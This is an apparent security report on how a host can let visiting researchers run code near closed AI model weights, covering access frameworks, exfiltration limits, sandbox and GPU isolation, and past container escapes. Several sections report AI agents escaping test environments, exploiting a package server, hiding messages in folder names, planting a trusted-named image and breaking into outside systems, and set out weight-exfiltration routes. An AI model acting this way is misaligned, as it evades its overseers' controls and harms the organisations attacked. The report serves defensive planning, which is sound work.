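# Visiting researchers' code as a security risk to hosted AI model weights

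## Hosted weights, visiting researchers and what their experiments need

A large AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Developers of the strongest closed models therefore keep the weights on machines they control and let customers use the model over a network. An organisation that does this is the model's host.

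Visiting researchers, who may work on site or remotely, often want to see what a hosted model computes on the way to an answer, and to change part of that computation and observe the effect. They do this by writing programs. Any program that runs on the machines holding the weights could alter the weights or be used for exfiltration, the removal of secrets from the host's systems without permission. A host that wants outside research has to decide which programs to accept, where to run them and what to let out afterwards.

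Giving researchers copies of the model would avoid the difficulty, but copies have leaked before. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe one such leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Once a file is shared there, no one can withdraw it. Hosting the weights and having researchers submit their code prevents this kind of leak, but it means running outsiders' code beside the weights.

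### What a running model holds in memory

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through many layers. In its simplest form a layer computes

h′ = f(Wh),

where h is the incoming vector, W is a matrix of weights and f is a simple fixed function that acts on each entry. W stays the same for every user and every question. The numbers in h and h′ depend on the text that the model is processing, and these are the activations. The length of the vector is the model's width.

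A gradient measures how much a quantity would change in response to a small change in each of the numbers it depends on. In training, the quantity is the model's error (the "loss") and the numbers are the weights, so the gradient has one entry per weight and is as large as the model. A researcher can also take the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is far smaller and shows which changes to the text would push the model towards a given answer.

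All this arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. In this report, "kernel" alone always means a GPU program, and "operating-system kernel" means the core program that controls the machine. Most researchers use the kernels that come with standard software libraries, but someone who needs an unusual operation, or needs it to run fast, may write a custom one. While an ordinary GPU runs the model, the GPU's memory holds the weights in readable form, along with the activations that the researcher has come to study.

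### The layers between a visitor's program and the weights

Interpretability researchers, who study why models behave as they do, usually load the model into their own program and attach interventions, which are pieces of code that read or change activations while the model runs. The weights are then variables in the same program, so the researcher can save them to a file with one more line of code. RAND, the American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its user full access to the weights.

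A host can start by running the visitor's code in a separate process. The operating-system kernel gives each process, or running program, its own area of memory and blocks it from the others. The visitor's process then requests copies of activations from the model's process. This separation depends on the format of the messages. Python's standard format for passing objects between programs can carry instructions that run when the object is loaded, so a host that carelessly accepts requests in that format may let the visitor's code run inside the model's process.

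A container goes further by giving a group of processes their own view of files, users and network connections. But all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, and a flaw in it can expose them all. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a small supervising program keeps the virtual machines apart, so an attacker who has taken over one still has to get past that program to reach the others.

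GPUs complicate the arrangement because programs reach the chip through a driver, a large piece of privileged software that passes along work and requests for memory. Code in a container has to call the host's driver to use a GPU, which opens a path out of the container. If the visitor's GPU kernel shares a chip with the model, the driver and the chip also have to keep the kernel's memory separate from the model's.

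The network is the last layer, because code that has read the weights must still send them somewhere. Frontier models are large, so a slow connection can delay the theft. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send over an open connection of 10 gigabits per second, but it can take years if a checkpoint limits the connection to a very low speed. Engineers combine several of these layers into a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can read, write and contact. However, customers' code has escaped from sandboxes on shared AI platforms.

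### Malicious visitors, stolen accounts and compromised software

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Most have precedents in real attacks on other targets. An organisation that hosts visiting researchers can group these methods into three situations, and a defence against one may do little against another.

The visitor may be malicious. RAND's human intelligence category includes bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and access that the organisation has approved. Background checks and contracts are relevant to this case.

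Someone else may be using the visitor's account. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in August 2025, attackers stole the login tokens of an AI chatbot that many firms had connected to their Salesforce customer databases, and used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. A background check on the legitimate user doesn't protect against stolen credentials, but hardware login keys and credentials that expire quickly help.

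In the third situation, the visitor is honest and the account is secure, but the software is compromised. Research code depends on dozens of packages that strangers maintain. RAND's precedents include the December 2022 compromise of a package used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. A researcher who installs such a package unknowingly submits hostile code. Identity checks can't detect this, so the host has to limit what the code can do.

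The number of visitors matters as much as their quality. Suppose that each account has a probability p of compromise over some period, by any of these routes, and that the accounts are independent of one another. With N accounts the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 1% and N = 200 this comes to about 87%. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate for visiting AI researchers, but even at one tenth of that rate the chance is about 18%. Independence is the weaker assumption, because researchers who install the same package share its risk. In the extreme case, the chance that anything goes wrong falls back to 1%, but all 200 accounts would then be compromised on the same day. A large facility should plan for both cases, which means assuming that some code on its machines will be hostile at some point.

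Recent programmes for outsiders at the leading companies are much smaller. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company has begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. The METR team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With six accounts and the same 1%, the formula gives about 6%. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that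 OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such embedding because a short test before release can miss dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally, and because an outsider cannot examine the procedures around the model through a query interface. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it sells and seeks such work. A company that lets a few assessors it knows by name judge its risks on its own laptops is also doing something different from running a shared instrument for hundreds of scientists with their own questions. Neither programme is evidence that a closed frontier model is yet available as a shared instrument.

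### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and used their views to define five security levels. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | The system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
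| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups with little interest in this target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations to which the strongest states give priority |

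In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach for now. For visiting researchers, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. A visitor whose code runs near the weights is an insider for security purposes, and SL3 is the lowest level that addresses insiders at all.

At SL3, no one may read the weights directly, not even an authorised employee. RAND offers three alternatives, and the choice among them recurs in most later designs.

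The first is a fixed query interface, a set of calls that the host defines and reviews. Users cannot submit code. Customers may send and receive text. Trusted researchers may get two further calls, one that runs the model forwards from an input vector to its last layer and another that carries a gradient from the last layer back to the input. The review has to be strict because a call can look harmless and still expose the weights. A call that returns a single weight by its position could reveal the whole model if someone used it a trillion times. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a call that runs the model with any loss function the user chooses and returns the loss.

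Under the second alternative, the researcher may run arbitrary code alongside the weights, but the host limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests keeping total yearly output below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. Its examples include a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and a limit of 50 accounts.

These figures are inconsistent for a one-terabyte model, because fifty quotas of 1 GB a month add up to 600 GB a year, whereas 1% of the model is 10 GB. The gap matters because, according to RAND, a thief can store each weight in four bits and still have a model that works reasonably well. That shrinks a model with a trillion weights to 500 GB, which would take one account about 42 years to copy out within its quota, but fifty accounts only ten months. The weights are therefore protected by the limit on all visitors together, and each visitor's share of it shrinks as more visitors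 are added. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to it.

The third alternative is a guarded room where engineers may run any code and see any output on a computer with no network connection. The guards make sure no storage device enters or leaves. This suits research that needs the most flexibility, but RAND concedes that it costs more and is hard to scale.

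SL3 also allows at most 100 people to use the capped interface for arbitrary code, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies of the weights. A facility for 200 visiting programmers would exceed the first limit even without counting the host's own staff. At SL4 the host enforces the output limit in hardware and runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.

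RAND says the levels are meant for calibration and are not a standard. They cover only theft and don't address a visitor who alters the weights so that the model misbehaves for its next user.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Tampering does appear in a May 2026 paper by Hurel and colleagues on how risk varies with the kind of access an outsider gets. The paper considers only closed frontier models. The team held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and people from the AI companies. Google supported the project and has a stake in the question because it develops closed models, but the views are the authors' own.

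The resulting table, the Access–Risk Matrix, lists kinds of access down the side and kinds of harm across the top. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes indirectly.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Manipulation of the model | Accidental exposure |
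|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | No rating | Low |
| Reading internals | High | No rating | High |
| Writing internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tools and scaffolding, including code execution | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Reading and writing thus carry different dangers, though people often treat "deep access" as one thing. But the rows are broad. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its "high" rating for theft is based on direct exfiltration of the weights and theft of the model's architecture. The rating is therefore little guide to the risk from a researcher who receives only activations from one layer. "Writing internals" also covers both temporary changes to activations, which vanish when the run ends, and permanent changes to the weights.

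Hurel and colleagues gave code execution no rating for theft, but this should not be read as a finding of safety. The row covers tools that extend what the model can do, such as a code interpreter or a connection to outside services, and the main concern there is a back door in one of those tools. No row covers a visitor's own program running on the machine that holds the weights. The closest is computing infrastructure, where they rate theft as a medium risk and mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use.

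The authors call all the ratings indicative and open to revision, and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Their account of current practice is better supported. They found no shared international standard for outside access to frontier models, and companies decide case by case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including access to internal components where appropriate, but does not define how much is sufficient.

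### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that belonged to the researchers' own organisation, 9 studied openly available models, and 2 used a mix of sources. None relied solely on a hosted interface, which is striking even though the sample leans towards insiders because the search started from the publications of five AI laboratories. Seven interviewees, all with academic posts, said that access decided which projects they took up.

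The interviews suggest that interpretability researchers need to run their own code. One researcher said that the work currently needs "full code access to the model in some complicated way". Another, more hopeful, thought that some methods could work without showing the researcher any numbers. Causal tracing, for example, disturbs the computation at many points and maps where the disturbance changes the answer, and the researcher does not need to see the activations themselves. A third objected that even this would reveal much of the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its parts.

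Bucknall and Trager's classification of access also distinguishes using a value from seeing it. They observe that a researcher can train a classifier on activations without viewing them, and can switch off part of a model without knowing what that part contained. A host could therefore compute on the activations on its own systems and release only the result. Yet none of the core features they recommend for a first research interface lets a researcher read or change an activation. Those features are information about the model, output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and families of related models.

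Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outsiders with black-box access, who see only a model's inputs and outputs, can show that a failure exists but can hardly ever show that one is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter the user's opinions. An auditor checking whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently may miss a case where it does, however many test conversations they run. The auditor has better evidence that it doesn't if no classifier can tell from the model's activations which kind of user is speaking, because the model then appears to lack the information it would need to treat them differently.

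Casper and colleagues also use the term "de facto white-box" access for what an organization hosting visiting researchers would like to build, a system that lets outsiders run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. In their comparison, this allows every technique that full possession of the weights allows, including gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. That follows from the definition, but they call designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once an open research problem. Some exported values, such as products of weights and activations, may let a recipient reconstruct the parameters. One proposal they discuss is to have researchers write and test their code on a mock model, then run the finished code on the real one. Another is to have auditors work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than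 300 inspectors do.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It stresses that such access gives results that reflect how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is a persuasive argument for giving auditors only black-box access when their questions are about behaviour, but a scientist can learn little from it about how the model produces that behaviour.

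### Five reference experiments

Different kinds of "access" require a host to permit very different things, so it helps to consider specific tasks and their sizes. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1 TB. If it has a width of 10,000 and its activations use two bytes per number, one activation vector, for one token at one layer, takes up 20 KB.

| Experiment | What the code must do to the model | Smallest useful result | What leaves if the researcher works elsewhere |
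|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a linear probe | Read activations | 20 KB | 20 GB for a million vectors |
| 2. Patch or steer activations | Read and overwrite activations during a run | A few kilobytes of text or scores | 20 KB per saved vector |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | Read activations in bulk | 6.4 GB | 10 TB for 500 million vectors |
| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | Carry gradients back to the input | A short text | 20 KB per token at every step |
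| 5. Inspect weight matrices | Read the weights | 20 KB or so of summary figures | 100 MB per matrix |

A linear probe is the simplest classifier that can answer a question like the one about sycophancy. The researcher collects activation vectors h from texts with known labels and finds a direction w such that the dot product w · h is high for one label and low for the other. The probe has 10,000 numbers, one for each entry of the vector. Its training data is a million times larger, so it matters a great deal whether the researcher trains the probe at the host or on their own computer.

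In patching, the researcher saves an activation from one run and uses it to replace the corresponding activation in a second run with a different text. If the model's answer changes, that point in the model carried relevant information. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular direction. Both methods transfer little data but can require many runs. Testing every position of a 100-token text at every layer of a 100-layer model takes 10,000 runs. Both methods also need code that changes activations during the run, so an interface that only returns recorded activations cannot support them.

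A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to break activations into meaningful parts. It turns each vector h into a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. It is trained to rebuild h accurately from few active features, in the hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept. With 160,000 features, it needs two matrices of 160,000 by 10,000, or 3.2 billion numbers in total, which take 6.4 GB at two bytes each. Training one puts more strain on a host than any of the other four tasks. Training on 500 million vectors means 10 TB of activations, ten times the size of the model, so any limit on outgoing data that let the vectors through would also let the weights through. The training therefore has to happen beside the model, and researchers often write custom kernels to make it fast.

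The gradient search looks for a text that makes the model do something specific, such as ignore its safety training. At each step, the researcher computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and changes the tokens expected to improve the loss most. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches of this kind on open models and happened to work on these closed models too. The gradients for a 20-token text take up 400 KB per step, or 400 MB over a thousand steps. The researcher could run this search using only RAND's pair of forward and backward calls, without submitting any code.

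Inspecting weight matrices is the awkward case because the researcher is studying what the host must keep secret. A researcher might compute a matrix's singular values, which show how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, these take up about 20 KB, while exporting the matrix itself would release 100 MB, a ten-thousandth of the model. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk, and RAND is unsure whether even 1% would be useful to a thief. Both judgements hold only if the host tracks the total exported by all visitors, because 200 researchers who each took 50 different matrices would together have the whole model.

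## Customer code that escaped on shared AI platforms

A host that lets researchers run these experiments with their own code faces a problem that commercial AI platforms already have. These platforms run many customers' models on shared machines, and an uploaded model often includes code. Security researchers and, in 2026, AI agents have used such code to reach other people's systems and data. Published accounts of these cases show which boundaries failed.

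### Hugging Face in 2024 and 2026

Hugging Face runs a public library of AI models and lets people try many of them on its own machines. In 2024 the security company Wiz tested whether an uploaded model could reach other customers' data. The team copied a legitimate model, added code to it and uploaded it privately. The file used pickle, a Python format that can contain executable code. Hugging Face scanned such files and flagged the dangerous ones but ran them anyway, because many users still relied on the format. When the team sent the model a question, the platform loaded the file and the code ran.

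The boundary between data and programs had failed. A research host that accepts code gives up this boundary from the start, so the next steps matter more.

The code was now running in a container on a machine that Hugging Face rented from Amazon. Each machine in Amazon's cloud can fetch its own credentials from an internal address, and the platform's network rules let customers' containers reach that address too. The code could therefore fetch the machine's credentials and act as the machine. Wiz recommended a setting that blocks containers from reaching the address. Its team had seen this weakness so often that it had already included it in a public hacking game.

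The third boundary to fail was permissions inside the cluster, the group of machines that ran the containers. With the machine's identity, Wiz could list the cluster's containers and read stored secrets, the passwords and keys that services use to connect to one another. Those secrets could be used to reach other customers' private models. Wiz calls this a container escape, but the steps it published relied on valid credentials and did not need a flaw in the operating-system kernel.

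Wiz found a second route through Spaces, a service that hosts customers' applications. Hugging Face confined running applications well, but code that ran while an application was being built could reach an internal store of container images, the files from which containers start. The store also held other customers' images, which Wiz could have replaced with its own. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal stores and limiting what each user can change. A research host would make the same mistake if it confined experiments strictly but installed visitors' packages on a less protected machine.

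Wiz worked with Hugging Face to mitigate these problems, and Hugging Face then began scanning its systems with tools that Wiz sells. A careful host might not fail in the same way. Anyone could open an account on the platform, and an administrator could have corrected each of the faulty settings. A host with a few dozen known visitors could also give each of them a separate cluster with no shared secrets. Still, Wiz had only an ordinary customer's rights, and prompt software updates alone would not have stopped it.

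Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar sequence two years later. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder took over the machine, collected credentials and moved into several clusters over a weekend in July. The intruder was a group of AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing. They had escaped their test environment and were looking for material that would help them solve their exercises. OpenAI reports that they went from running code in one container to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

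Hugging Face closed the faults, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. But although the company had already dealt with the 2024 findings, its platform still had a path from a customer's file to the credentials of whole clusters. This time the path began with a dataset, which a host may be less inclined to treat as code.

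### Two flaws in NVIDIA's container software

Wiz got around the container in 2024 by using credentials, but some flaws let code escape from the container itself. Two were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host because it attaches the GPU and the driver's files as a container starts.

NVIDIA disclosed the first flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists the affected versions as toolkit 1.16.1 and earlier, and 24.6.1 and earlier of the GPU Operator, which manages GPU software across a cluster. The toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, so an attacker could change it in between. A specially made container image could then reach the host's files. The flaw affected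 the default configuration, but not installations that attached GPUs through a newer method called CDI.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132*, a copy of the record that NVIDIA assigned, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) rates it at 8.3. The higher score is for an easy attack by someone who already has basic privileges, and the lower is for a difficult attack that needs no privileges. Both assume that another person has to take part, for example by starting the image. This requirement would do little to protect a research host, because starting visitors' images would be part of its daily work.

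Wiz found the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which became public in July 2025. It let code in a container take full control of the host machine. According to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025), it affected all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and GPU Operator versions up to 25.3.0. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.0 (critical) in *CVE-2025-23266*. The flaw was in "hooks", small programs that prepare a container as it starts. Version 1.17.8 fixed it, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)*.

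A host that installs updates quickly is exposed to such a flaw only until the fix is released, but it can't know whether anyone else found the flaw first. Hosts have good reason to plan for another serious escape through this component, since there were two in ten months.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Even if NVIDIA's toolkit had no flaws, a container would share the host's operating-system kernel and GPU driver. A program in a container gets files, memory and network connections from that kernel through several hundred kinds of system call, and a mistake in the code behind any one of them can give the program control of the machine. The GPU driver accepts many more requests and has similar privileges.

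OpenAI's agents exploited a weakness of this kind on 19 July 2026. They noticed that the machine hosting their container ran a version of the Linux kernel with a recently published flaw. They adapted the published attack code, took control of the machine and moved on to connected systems.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw that those remaining calls can reach. GPU work is a partial exception, because gVisor passes many GPU requests on to the host's driver.

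A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel. If the host assigns it a whole GPU, the virtual machine can also run its own copy of the GPU driver, so a flaw in that driver exposes only that virtual machine.

| Boundary | What the visitor's code can attack directly | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's operating-system kernel and GPU driver | Very small |
| gVisor | gVisor, a limited part of the host's kernel, and the GPU driver | Slower system calls; some programs don't run |
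| Virtual machine with its own GPU | The supervising program and the GPU itself | A GPU reserved for one visitor; slower starts; another operating system to maintain |

gVisor's slower system calls matter most to programs that constantly open files or send messages. A long GPU calculation makes few such calls, so gVisor slows most research code only modestly. The main drawback of virtual machines is idle GPUs. After the July incident, OpenAI required all work in the affected research environment to run in micro-VMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly.

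These boundaries protect the weights only if the visitor's code runs on the other side. The host therefore has to run the model outside the visitor's virtual machine and send activations in. This suits the first reference experiment, the linear probe. It also works for the third, the sparse autoencoder, because its 10 TB of activations would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second internal link in a little over two hours. The gradient search moves far less data.

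Patching is more awkward because the model has to stop at the chosen layer and wait for the visitor's virtual machine to return a changed activation. This delay occurs in each of the 10,000 runs of a full patching study unless the host accepts the replacement values in advance. Visitors cannot inspect weight matrices this way, because their code would need the weights themselves.

### Code that already has the weights

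In the usual research set-up, the weights are variables in the visitor's own program. Hostile code that has a way to send them out can steal them without escaping from a container or a virtual machine, so the host's security depends on controlling how data can leave.

Weights could leave over a network connection, but also in any file that the researcher may take home. The third reference experiment legitimately produces a 6.4 GB result, and hostile code could fill a file of that size with weights. At four bits per weight, 79 such files would hold the entire trillion-weight model.

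OpenAI's incident shows that a supposedly closed environment can still have a way out. The test agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server instead of the internet. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got online by exploiting a flaw in the package server, which had an outside connection, without having to break out of the virtual machine.

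In May, agents had also begun leaving each other notes as files on the package server. In July, after OpenAI had restricted the requests they could make, agents found a way to put messages in folder names. A research host's servers for packages, datasets or shared results could carry stolen data in the same way if visitors can write to them. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not be enough, since the agents also sent commands to the captured Hugging Face machines, and received the results, through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform.

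A customer's container can be compromised even when the isolation between customers holds. During the same episode, the agents took over an application that someone was running without a login requirement on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its platform and isolation had not been compromised. But the agents could run whatever they liked in that customer's container, and they used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. If the container had held model weights, Modal's isolation would not have protected them.

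### Model files and packages from strangers

Honest visitors can bring in hostile code through a downloaded model as well as a compromised package. Many recent models have unusual designs that standard software can't reconstruct from a configuration file, so their creators publish Python code with the weights. If a user turns on an option such as "trust remote code", that code runs with all the user's privileges when the model loads.

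Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined five libraries of shared models and found about 45,000 repositories with custom code. Most of that code may be harmless. They also read more than 600 discussions among developers. They report that unsafe default settings are common, that the libraries enforce security unevenly and that many developers misunderstand what the trust option permits. The threats they describe include a thief hijacking a respected author's account and changing the code behind a popular model, and an attacker altering a stored copy while leaving the original untouched.

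Avoiding pickle reduces this risk but does not remove it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found flaws in three research libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce, and one from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university. All three could run code hidden in a model's metadata, the settings that describe how to build the model. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors, a file format designed to prevent code from running. The format was sound, but the libraries passed the accompanying settings to a tool that could call any Python function.

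The flaw in NVIDIA's library, NeMo, had probably existed since 2020. NVIDIA fixed it (CVE-2025-23304) in version 2.3.2, Salesforce fixed its own (CVE-2026-22584) in July 2025, and the third team updated its code in June 2025. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. NVIDIA's fix is a useful model for a host that accepts configuration files from visitors. Before NeMo loads an item specified in a file, it now checks the item against a list of permitted items. The tool's own developers had tried a list of forbidden functions, but an attacker could easily get around it by calling a forbidden function under another name.

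Copying approved packages to an internal server helps only if the server is secure. OpenAI's agents stored their own container image on the package server under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other work used it, but the next user to request the trusted image could have received the agents' version.

### The cost of finding flaws

Attacks like these used to need skilled people with time to spare, and a host could hope that few of them would target it. AI has weakened that protection. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

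AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network by December. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Its corporate, management and research sections are administered separately, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The designers did not plant a way in. Each model started on a machine with a network connection but no account in the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section without human help.

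GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

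The test was easier than AISI intended because a mistake in the router's set-up let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' built-in protection, and no person or AI was responding to the attack. The result therefore does not show how likely the models would be to break into a defended organisation, and the test did not include escaping from a GPU container. However, specialists who were trying to build a secure network missed the router mistake, and the models found and used it.

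Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that come closer to the search for new sandbox flaws, because models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy tasks, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the hardest group.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. For a research host, this means it can no longer rely on an obscure fault in its own set-up going unnoticed. The host can also use the same models to look for such faults first. Anthropic already has its models try to break out of its sandboxes so that it can repair the weaknesses they find.

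### Test environments with an open connection

Sometimes code can escape without exploiting a flaw because someone has left the boundary open. In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but the environment was connected by mistake. In July, Anthropic had attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding with the partner.

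The four incidents involved seven runs. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A research host that installs packages directly from PyPI could have been one of the fifteen.

Nobody involved had set out to attack these organisations. Anthropic attributes the models' conduct partly to recklessness in pursuing their task and partly to biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent doing interpretability research would misbehave, because the exercises instructed the models to hack something and Anthropic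 thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But they do show that a host should plan for an honest visitor whose AI agent goes beyond its instructions.

The open connection also went unnoticed for months. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A later search of 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity. A host that relies on reviewing its logs afterwards might not discover that weights were stolen until months later.

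Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to use a hardened sandbox without internet access by default, check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor the run live. Its own computing clusters block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that American agencies gave similar advice in October. Their voluntary guidance recommends technical limits, outside monitoring and independent audits, and warns against relying only on other AI systems to watch the models.

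A research host can easily adopt the first of these checks. Before each visitor's session, a small program inside the sandbox tries to contact an outside address, and the session starts only if the attempt fails. This check would have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises, but not the exit in OpenAI's environment, where direct connections failed as they should and the agents got out through a package server they had permission to use.

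## Custom GPU kernels on shared accelerators

A sandbox mostly limits what a program does on the machine's main processor. A kernel that the program sends to the GPU runs there without making system calls, and only the GPU's memory hardware and the driver's settings keep it away from other people's data. Since 2024, security researchers have found ways around these protections on several kinds of GPU. A host needs to know which findings apply to its hardware, and how much research it would lose by refusing custom kernels.

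### Why researchers write kernels

Some kernels save time by skipping multiplications by zero. In the sparse autoencoder experiment, rebuilding one activation vector means multiplying a vector of 160,000 features by a 160,000 by 10,000 matrix, which takes 1.6 billion multiplications. If only 100 features are active, such a kernel needs one million. The first half of the calculation, which finds the features, still takes 1.6 billion.

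Other kernels capture numbers that the standard software never stores. In a language model's attention step, each token draws information from earlier tokens, and the attention pattern is a table of how much it draws from each. A model computes many of these tables in every layer. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a single table has 10 billion entries and takes 20 GB at two bytes per entry. Most models therefore use a fused kernel, which combines several steps, computing the table piece by piece in a small, fast memory on the chip and discarding each piece immediately. An intervention placed between the model's steps therefore cannot read it. A researcher who wants to know which tokens receive the most attention can switch to slower software that stores the whole table, or write a fused kernel that also keeps a running total for each token.

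The autoencoder kernel can run on a separate GPU that receives activations from the model. The attention kernel replaces part of the model, so it has to run inside the model's process.

### How GPUs keep programs apart

When a program requests memory on an NVIDIA GPU, the driver fills in a page table, which maps the program's addresses to physical locations in GPU memory. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that each process has its own page tables. The GPU translates every address a kernel uses, so the kernel can reach only locations that the driver has entered in its process's tables. These tables are stored in GPU memory, alongside the users' data.

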